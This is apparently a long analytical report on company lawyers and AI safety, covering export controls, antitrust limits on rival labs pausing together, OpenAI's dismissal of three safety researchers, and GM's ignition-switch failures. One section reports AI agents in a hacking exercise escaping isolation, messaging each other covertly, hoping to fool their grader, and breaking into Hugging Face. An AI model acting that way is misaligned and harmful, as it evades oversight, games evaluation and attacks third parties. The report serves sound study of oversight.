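Observers disagreed about the government's motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and suggested that a long-running feud with Anthropic mattered more than fear of the model. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the withdrawal proved the voluntary programme was really compulsory approval.

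A company's lawyers must first work out what the order forbids. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a laboratory might have to deny some of its own researchers access to the model, including people who test its safety. It is less clear that answering a customer's question counts as an export. The Commerce Department has previously advised cloud companies that letting foreign customers use American computers is not in itself an export.

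The lawyers must also advise whether to obey the export order while they find out. Wilfully violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so few would tell a chief executive to keep the model online. The penalties under SB 53 are civil, fall on the company and are capped at $1 million per violation. Companies therefore obey export orders immediately, but may not do the same for a safety framework, even a legally binding one.

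The order would be difficult to challenge in court, because export controls rest on a statute and Congress exempted decisions under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. By contrast, Just Security pointed out that the June executive order cited no statute authorising compulsory licensing, and predicted that courts would quickly block a permit system without one. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled that export licensing of encryption code restricted free speech, but the court withdrew the opinion, so it set no lasting precedent.

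The company's state duties continue in the meantime. SB 53 lets it redact documents to protect national security, but it must describe what it removed as far as security allows and keep the full text for five years. If officials have told the company that its model is dangerous, its lawyers must also consider whether its published risk assessment is still accurate. Repeating a reassuring statement after the warning would be harder to defend as reasonable.

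Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI faced a less formal version of the same choice. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that, under government pressure, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that federal officials had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Its lawyers could have advised that the request was voluntary, but after the Anthropic order they could not have promised that refusing would be safe.

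The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In October, the legal site Lawfare was still listing open questions about the system. A lawyer advising on a release can read the state laws, but may have to rely on what officials say in private about the federal arrangement. The company's safety staff cannot check that advice against a published text.

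## Antitrust advice and safety cooperation between rival companies

In February 2026, Anthropic decided not to promise that it would pause alone. The obvious alternative is for rivals to slow down together, but competitors who agree to supply less of a product, or to supply it later, may break American antitrust law. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to advise against such agreements, even though they might slow the AI race more than other, much less risky forms of cooperation.

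### Why slowing down together can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. An agreement between rival AI companies to pause development is, in form, an agreement to limit output, as the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

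A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because sports teams must agree on some rules to have any games to sell. But the NCAA still lost, and AI companies already sell models without agreeing on a pace of development.

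Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no part in the market. A general counsel still has to consider the cost of a lawsuit, since the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and customers can all sue, and customers who win can recover three times their losses.

### Test results, common standards and pauses

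Sharing test results carries the least antitrust risk. If Anthropic told OpenAI about a trick that makes Claude explain how to grow a dangerous virus, OpenAI could check its own model for the same weakness without either company learning the other's prices or plans. The closest official guidance is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

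The risk grows if the conversation turns from safety to business. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against box makers who had told each other their recent prices on request, although they had never agreed what to charge. An engineer who mentions that a failed test will delay her company's next model by three months has similarly told a competitor that it does not need to hurry. Lawyers usually manage this risk by setting an agenda, sitting in on the meeting and stopping any talk of launch dates.

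Rival AI companies already share some information. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement between its members in March 2025, but has published few details of how it works. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats this exercise as a starting point for deeper cooperation.

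Common standards are riskier because they can exclude competitors. If the six largest companies agreed that every new model must pass $10 million of tests, they could easily afford it, but a small developer might have to give up. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its model code, and the Supreme Court let a verdict against them stand. Working through recognised standards bodies is safer, because Congress has directed courts to judge those bodies' work under the rule of reason.

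The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead analyses four designs proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models.

| Why the other developers stop | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
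| They have signed a contract to pause together | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output and refuse to consider the safety reasons |
| Each has a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them all to stop | Uncertain, because an independent auditor helps their case but one company's failure still stops another's work |
| A law requires it | None under antitrust law, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

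A safety contract between rival companies would restrain them much better than public pressure because it would include firm commitments, a way to check on each other and consequences for cheating. Those terms also make the contract legally dangerous, because a plaintiff could use each of them to prove that the companies made an agreement.

The nearest precedent for an agreement about the pace of innovation is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the main American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. An AI pause would delay a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protects it, but a court applying the *per se* rule would not consider that difference.

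### The Pacing the Frontier petition

In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Enterprise DNA, a business site, later counted 1,268 verified signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had formally endorsed the statement.

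Lawyers had little reason to object to a joint appeal to the government. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), courts have generally allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. Critics said the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Each company could lawfully stop its own work, but the signatories' point was that none wanted to stop alone.

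### The dispute over a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, whatever other companies did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging", and asked the government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

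Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that work with Anthropic and Google had been under way for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The two chief executives may have been talking about different activities, since companies can compare test results without an exemption but would take a legal risk by agreeing to limit the pace of development. Neither company has published its lawyers' advice.

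The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests can be consistent, because a company might want a waiver only until Congress acts. In October the Trump administration called the bid for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning that the largest companies wanted protection from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies had sought from Congress and regulators as broad, unlike the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

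Outside government, Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Antitrust experts responding to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were less hostile, but most of them opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The most common view was that existing law would be enough, with help from official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC are already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 and withdrew in 2024.

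Several experts recommended seeking a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favorable letter would reduce the risk of a federal lawsuit, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Informal encouragement from officials would offer even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from antitrust law because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

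Existing law may already offer companies fuller protection. The Defense Production Act of 1950 provides a defence to antitrust claims for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises to meet a threat to national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. No one has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI development, and using it would require a government official to attend the companies' discussions, which Amodei did not consider necessary.

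### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers and asked for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

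The plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked emails. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer, that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis accepted it by responding favourably the same day, and that Lehane confirmed the companies were working together. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

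Cautious antitrust lawyers have some support in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which showed each of them that the others had received it, and the distributors then imposed the restrictions it asked for. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer an agreement, although nobody had proved that the distributors discussed it. But the distributors had changed their behaviour, whereas a company can praise an essay without delaying a model. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court also required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that rivals behaved alike.

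The subscribers must also show that they lost something. Suppose 10 million of them pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that the slowdown made the service worth 5% less. They would lose $1 a month each, or $120 million a year, which the court would triple to $360 million. A lawyer comparing that with California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation could reasonably conclude that agreeing with rivals to be careful is a greater financial risk than breaking the company's own safety rules.

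The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) and that the companies may ask the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They object to private agreements taking the place of both, but they do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

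None of the companies immediately responded to the Associated Press, and no formal answer or court ruling is publicly known. Even if the suit fails, it may make executives more guarded. The plaintiffs were able to build their case because Amodei openly discussed his legal doubts, and a cautious general counsel might advise another chief executive not to mention antitrust. The public would then know less about why companies were not cooperating.

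### A real barrier or a convenient reason

Antitrust law is a real barrier to a binding agreement between companies to slow down. Anthropic asked federal officials for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allowed in 2024, long before the September debate. That makes it less likely that the company invented the concern to excuse its own pace in 2026.

Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for not sharing test results or incident reports with rivals, and no excuse at all for not slowing down alone. OpenAI needed nobody's permission for its training pause in August. A company that cites antitrust law for not delaying a dangerous model is really worried about losing customers to competitors, which may be a serious reason but is a commercial one. The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange is harder to interpret. The companies might have limited it to released models out of legal caution, since an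 unreleased model reveals a competitor's plans, but both also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep new models secret.

A request for a business review letter would be good evidence of a company's sincerity, because the company would have to describe exactly whom it wanted to talk to and what they would agree, and the Justice Department normally publishes the request with its answer. In late September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*), which suggests the companies had not yet given the authorities a detailed plan. Accepting a government observer, published minutes and an expiry date would also be evidence of sincerity, since a company that only wanted to discuss safety should have little difficulty with these conditions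 and one seeking protection from competition would probably resist them.

Another test is whether companies support legislation that would bind them as well as their rivals. In November Amodei proposed five principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. The law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a statute instead of an agreement with one another. But Amodei has offered only an outline, and his sincerity will be easier to judge once legislators propose a specific limit and Anthropic's lawyers comment on it.

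## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he talked to METR, the independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. An evaluator learns little if staff are afraid to answer its questions. OpenAI has not published the rules it accuses the three of breaking.

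### The Hugging Face break-in and METR's investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages and to reach the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown software flaws and login credentials left exposed online. The attack began in earnest on 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

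OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many were stuck on unsolvable exercises and hoped to learn how to fool the automated grader.

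OpenAI and METR agreed the terms on 29 July. The investigators could examine seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether it had handled the incident well. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could describe the terms of the work and tell readers if a redaction had affected its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

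OpenAI planned a two-day visit but extended it to six days after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators started with about 285 records of individual agents' work and finished with about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Expanding an investigation in this way depends on staff who can quickly decide what outsiders may see, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

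METR acknowledged that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it knew its conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions. It stood by its conclusions. The same concern could explain why METR declined to comment on the dismissals for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so its silence is not evidence for either side.

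### What OpenAI and the researchers say

In its first statement, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled information "outside established company procedures", and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it added that they had broken "clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not given specific reasons.

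The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October in posts on X and in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave an account of each case.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in person that he was being dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. It gave him no examples and nothing in writing. In the letter, the three said that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

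OpenAI's statements give his account some support. Forlini reported that the company did not link the dismissals to METR. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests this work was part of the problem. The statement covered all three researchers, so it does not show what OpenAI held against Korbak in particular.

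Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misconduct. He said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

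Balesni therefore accepts that he shared materials. The dispute is whether they were still sensitive after his edits, and whether his managers' knowledge amounted to permission. The executives and directors he says he worked with are best placed to answer the second question.

Wang, whose case did not involve an outside organisation, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and she coined the term "pacing" used in the July petition. By her account, she had received access to the inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it did not do. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's IT records should show whether and when she asked for her access to be removed, and how many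 messages she opened.

The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They argued they had no motive, because the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They said they had heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

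| | Not publicly contested | Disputed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He was METR's technical contact | Whether he broke a rule in that role | Which communications OpenAI objected to |
| Balesni | He dealt with outside safety organisations | Whether he shared anything he should not have | What he shared, with whom, and who approved it |
| Wang | She could read an executive's inbox | Whether her conduct justified dismissal | What the email records show |
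| All three | OpenAI dismissed them after an investigation | Whether its reasons were genuine and its rules clear | The rules, the evidence and the investigators' names |

OpenAI's refusal to give details is weak evidence of a pretext. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, and employment lawyers often advise them to say little because anything they write may be used in a lawsuit. The company may also want to protect its former employees' privacy.

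Privacy does not justify keeping the rules themselves secret. If OpenAI had explained, for example, that staff must not send evaluators unredacted training data, its remaining researchers could have avoided that and carried on with everything else. Without an explanation, a cautious researcher might avoid METR altogether. In an internal memo that it gave to NPR, OpenAI assured staff that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, but this would not help them work out which documents they can share.

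### The rules in force at the time

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its policies were clear, because it has not published the ones that applied to staff. The nearest public evidence is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. These assessors must sign non-disclosure agreements and get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work for OpenAI, the terms of the contract, and almost anything non-public that the assessor learns about OpenAI's technology.

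Those clauses limit what METR, as the assessor, could repeat, but they do not cover what Korbak could tell METR. An employee might reasonably assume it was safe to speak to someone who had signed such an agreement. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the agreement limits the damage from a disclosure but does not authorise one.

Both sides' descriptions of the rules could be accurate. OpenAI may have had a clear general rule against sharing confidential information without authorisation, but not have clearly stated what its METR contact was authorised to share. METR reported, for example, that it did not know why many of the agents had stopped working at the same moment early on 12 July. If the explanation involved how OpenAI schedules its computing, it would help to answer one of METR's seven questions but might also reveal something useful to a competitor. A general ban on unauthorised sharing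 would not settle whether Korbak was authorised to share it.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In the internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. This is awkward for OpenAI, which says its policies were already clear, although the leader may only have meant that the rules for outside work needed more detail.

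It is not public whether OpenAI's lawyers wrote the policies, advised on the dismissals or ran the investigation. Company lawyers commonly do all three. Korbak described a meeting with the head of safety and a security guard who took his badge, but did not mention a lawyer. If lawyers directed the investigation, attorney-client privilege would probably protect their interview notes.

California's SB 53 would give someone in Korbak's position little protection, because METR is not among the bodies to which safety staff can report under the law. An employee who told METR too much could not rely on the law, even if the company had invited METR in.

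### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff for alleged leaks before. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported in April 2024 that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, and Silicon UK noted it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked.

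Aschenbrenner had worked on the team studying how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. He later said that he had sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security after a serious security incident, and that the company had reprimanded him for it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, he said a company lawyer had questioned him about his views on security and his loyalty, and that OpenAI had then searched his files. He said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a sensitive detail.

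Zvi Mowshowitz warned that this was only one side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded in more than a week. The company later told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure.

Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's. Each man says he removed the sensitive parts of a document before sending it to outsiders, OpenAI decided that he had broken its rules, and the document is not public. Korbak's case is different because OpenAI had brought METR in, whereas Aschenbrenner chose his own readers. Dismissing someone for answering an invited investigator's questions would be harder to defend than dismissing someone for sending out a document without approval.

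The earlier case also involved a lawyer in a definite role, though Aschenbrenner's account is the only source for this. After that dispute, OpenAI's legal department had good reason to write down what safety staff could share and with whom, but it is unknown whether it did.

### A rule that allows work with an outside evaluator

A company needs some confidentiality even from a trusted evaluator. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, for example, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version to protect its intellectual property. A ban on all unapproved sharing would protect such material, but it would leave METR's contact asking for permission dozens of times a day or guessing. For the Hugging Face investigation, a more useful rule might have read like this:

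> Until 31 August, members of the incident team may discuss the break-in with the three investigators named below. You may show them agent records and message logs, and explain how we collected them. You need written approval to share model weights, training methods or customer data. The head of safety will decide on requests within four hours, after consulting a lawyer. If you believe that people or outside systems are in immediate danger, you must tell the investigators at once and report it to us the same day. We will not discipline anyone who follows this rule in good faith.

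The list of names determines who counts as "METR". OpenAI already uses this method with subcontractors. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* requires them to keep an accurate staffing plan and have their people accept confidentiality obligations. It also bars those people from similar work for another AI laboratory without written approval. That condition would suit a contractor better than an evaluator, which is valuable partly because it can compare companies.

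If a company defines the material in advance, staff can answer most questions without asking anyone. Written approval for the rest protects the employee as much as the company. If Korbak had had emails approving each unusual disclosure, OpenAI could not easily have treated those disclosures as misconduct, and he could have shown the emails to the oversight bodies he wrote to.

The deadline matters because AI agents can act quickly. In the Hugging Face attack, they went from their first working exploit to running commands on the company's servers in less than a day. A two-day approval process could take longer than the whole incident.

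Under the emergency route, an employee could exaggerate a danger to justify a disclosure. Joshua Achiam made a similar objection in 2024 to letting staff disclose secrets on their own judgment. The objection is weaker here because the information would go only to three people who had already signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI would learn of the disclosure the same day.

A lawyer should not handle the approvals alone. Lawyers take the blame when a secret gets out, but seldom when an evaluator misses something because nobody would answer its question, so they have a reason to refuse. A safety executive who must record each refusal, and knows the evaluator may publish it, has a reason to weigh the risk of a leak against the risk of a missed problem.

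Balesni's work would be harder to fit into such a rule. He dealt with several organisations over a long period, and some discussions concerned companies jointly limiting a kind of technology, which raises antitrust questions. OpenAI could still have named a working group, approved its agenda and had a lawyer check each document before it left the company. That would have been slower than the "high-trust, high-bandwidth" contact with outsiders that Korbak and colleagues wanted to preserve, but staff would have known what was allowed.

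### Employee-like access and the November contracts

On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals became public, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of OpenAI's employees, following a similar pledge by Amodei for Anthropic. Outside experts, supported by Geoffrey Hinton, soon published conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI then set its own conditions, including time to fix problems before assessors published them.

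In their letter, the researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI said it remained committed to the evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found.

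| Assessor | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
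| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the staff and any further access |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

The agreements address the fear that OpenAI would drop METR, but not the fear of narrower access. The non-profit Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. Transluce expects deeper access in early 2027,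 so the gap may narrow.

Transluce's contract is better than METR's July terms in some respects. Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The contract is much stricter in another way, because it bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. METR could not have published most of its August findings under this restriction.

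Apollo agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

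This makes a candid conversation less dangerous for the company, which should make it easier to let staff speak freely. But Transluce's published terms cover what its own people may see and publish, and do not explain what an OpenAI employee may tell them without risking dismissal.

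## Company lawyers and safety in cars, tobacco and cybersecurity

There is little public evidence about lawyers inside AI companies, but there is more from other industries. General Motors gave an investigator access to its files after a defective part killed people, a federal judge studied decades of tobacco industry documents, and three researchers interviewed the lawyers who manage companies' responses to cyberattacks.

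### General Motors and the ignition switch

In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) began fitting the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A bump in the road or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags. GM did not recall the cars until February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

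GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whose law firm already worked for the company, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people. In July 2014 he answered senators' questions alongside Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, and Michael Millikin, its general counsel. The transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015).

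Engineers made the first mistakes. In 2004 and 2005 they knew the cars stalled but did not treat this as a safety problem, because they did not realise the airbags would fail too. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the weak switch, authorised a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number. He later told GM's investigators that he had never changed the switch, so they could not work out why newer cars had fewer crashes in which the airbags failed.

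GM's lawyers learned about the defect through injury claims.

| Date | What reached the legal department | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which linked the switch to the failed airbags | A paralegal sent it to the safety regulator, and no one in the department opened it again until 2014 |
| October 2010 to April 2012 | Three warnings from outside lawyers that GM could face punitive damages | The engineers' investigation dragged on, and nobody told the general counsel or the board |
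| April 2013 | Proof from a victim's expert that GM had changed the switch, and a fourth warning | GM settled that victim's case in September |
| February 2014 | The general counsel hears of the defect | GM recalls the cars |

Punitive damages are extra money that a jury can award to punish outrageous conduct. People who knew the evidence had therefore warned GM's lawyers that it might appall a jury, but the lawyers used these warnings mainly to estimate what a case would cost. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that GM paid $5 million to settle the 2013 case after an adviser warned of a "substantial adverse verdict". The settlement ended the lawsuit, but the other cars stayed on the road for another five months. Senator Claire McCaskill called this approach "whack-a-mole to minimize liability in individual lawsuits".

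Millikin testified that he first heard of the defect in the first week of February 2014, although he thought his staff had known enough to act since April 2013. At the time, only settlements above $5 million needed his approval, so even the 2013 case did not have to reach him. The size of a settlement is a poor measure of how dangerous a defect is. McCaskill pointed out that the family of an 81-year-old victim could expect little compensation because the victim was near the end of her life. A defect that killed only elderly drivers would therefore produce small settlements that never reached the general counsel.

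The lawyers' concerns did reach engineers, but without much urgency. *A Failure to Start*, an article in the in-house lawyers' journal ACC Docket, reports that a junior lawyer who raised the possibility of a recall heard that engineers were already working on the problem. The lawyer got the "vibe" that the legal department had done all it could. GM staff also told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. That belief was enough to stop staff from taking notes, whether or not any lawyer had told them not to.

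GM was not open with its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), either. Senator Kelly Ayotte said the company had answered the agency's questions about crashes by citing attorney-client privilege. Millikin replied that GM had sent most of those answers before he became general counsel in 2009.

The ACC Docket article defends the lawyers against one of Valukas's criticisms, that they failed to notice a trend in the claims. It argues that trends look obvious only in hindsight, and gives an invented example in which yearly ignition claims go from 3 to 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12. If such claims arrived at a steady rate, chance would produce a rise that steep about once in 200 tries. A lawyer watching only ignition switches ought to notice it, but one watching 200 components should expect to see one such rise by luck. This is a reasonable defence of busy lawyers, but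 GM did not need a trend to find the defect, because the trooper had found the cause by investigating a single crash and his report was in the legal department's files. The article accepts that GM had never settled whether its lawyers were supposed to look for safety problems.

GM dismissed 15 people, including a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases and the vice president for regulatory affairs, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Valukas cleared Millikin and found no deliberate cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". Some of the dismissed staff received money beyond what they had already earned. Millikin told senators that their agreements let them speak to regulators, but he did not know whether they could speak to reporters.

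Millikin then required that he review every case involving a death or serious injury before GM settled it or went to trial, whatever the amount, and look for unresolved engineering questions. A senior lawyer became chief legal adviser to the new vice president for vehicle safety. NHTSA fined GM $35 million for failing to report the defect within five working days, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014).

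An AI company could easily copy the rule on fatal cases. Suppose its lawyers settle three lawsuits in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm late in very long conversations. They may be the first in the company to see that the chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, and the engineers need to know this before a fourth case occurs.

GM's difficulty in gathering evidence applies less to AI companies. GM had to wait for crashes and piece together what had happened, whereas an AI company that keeps its users' conversations can search them for other cases of a failure within days. It can also change a model for all users at once. However, nobody outside an AI company routinely examines harmful conversations the way police investigate fatal crashes. If the company's own staff do not look, there may be no equivalent of the Wisconsin trooper to find the failure.

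### Tobacco lawyers and research on smoking

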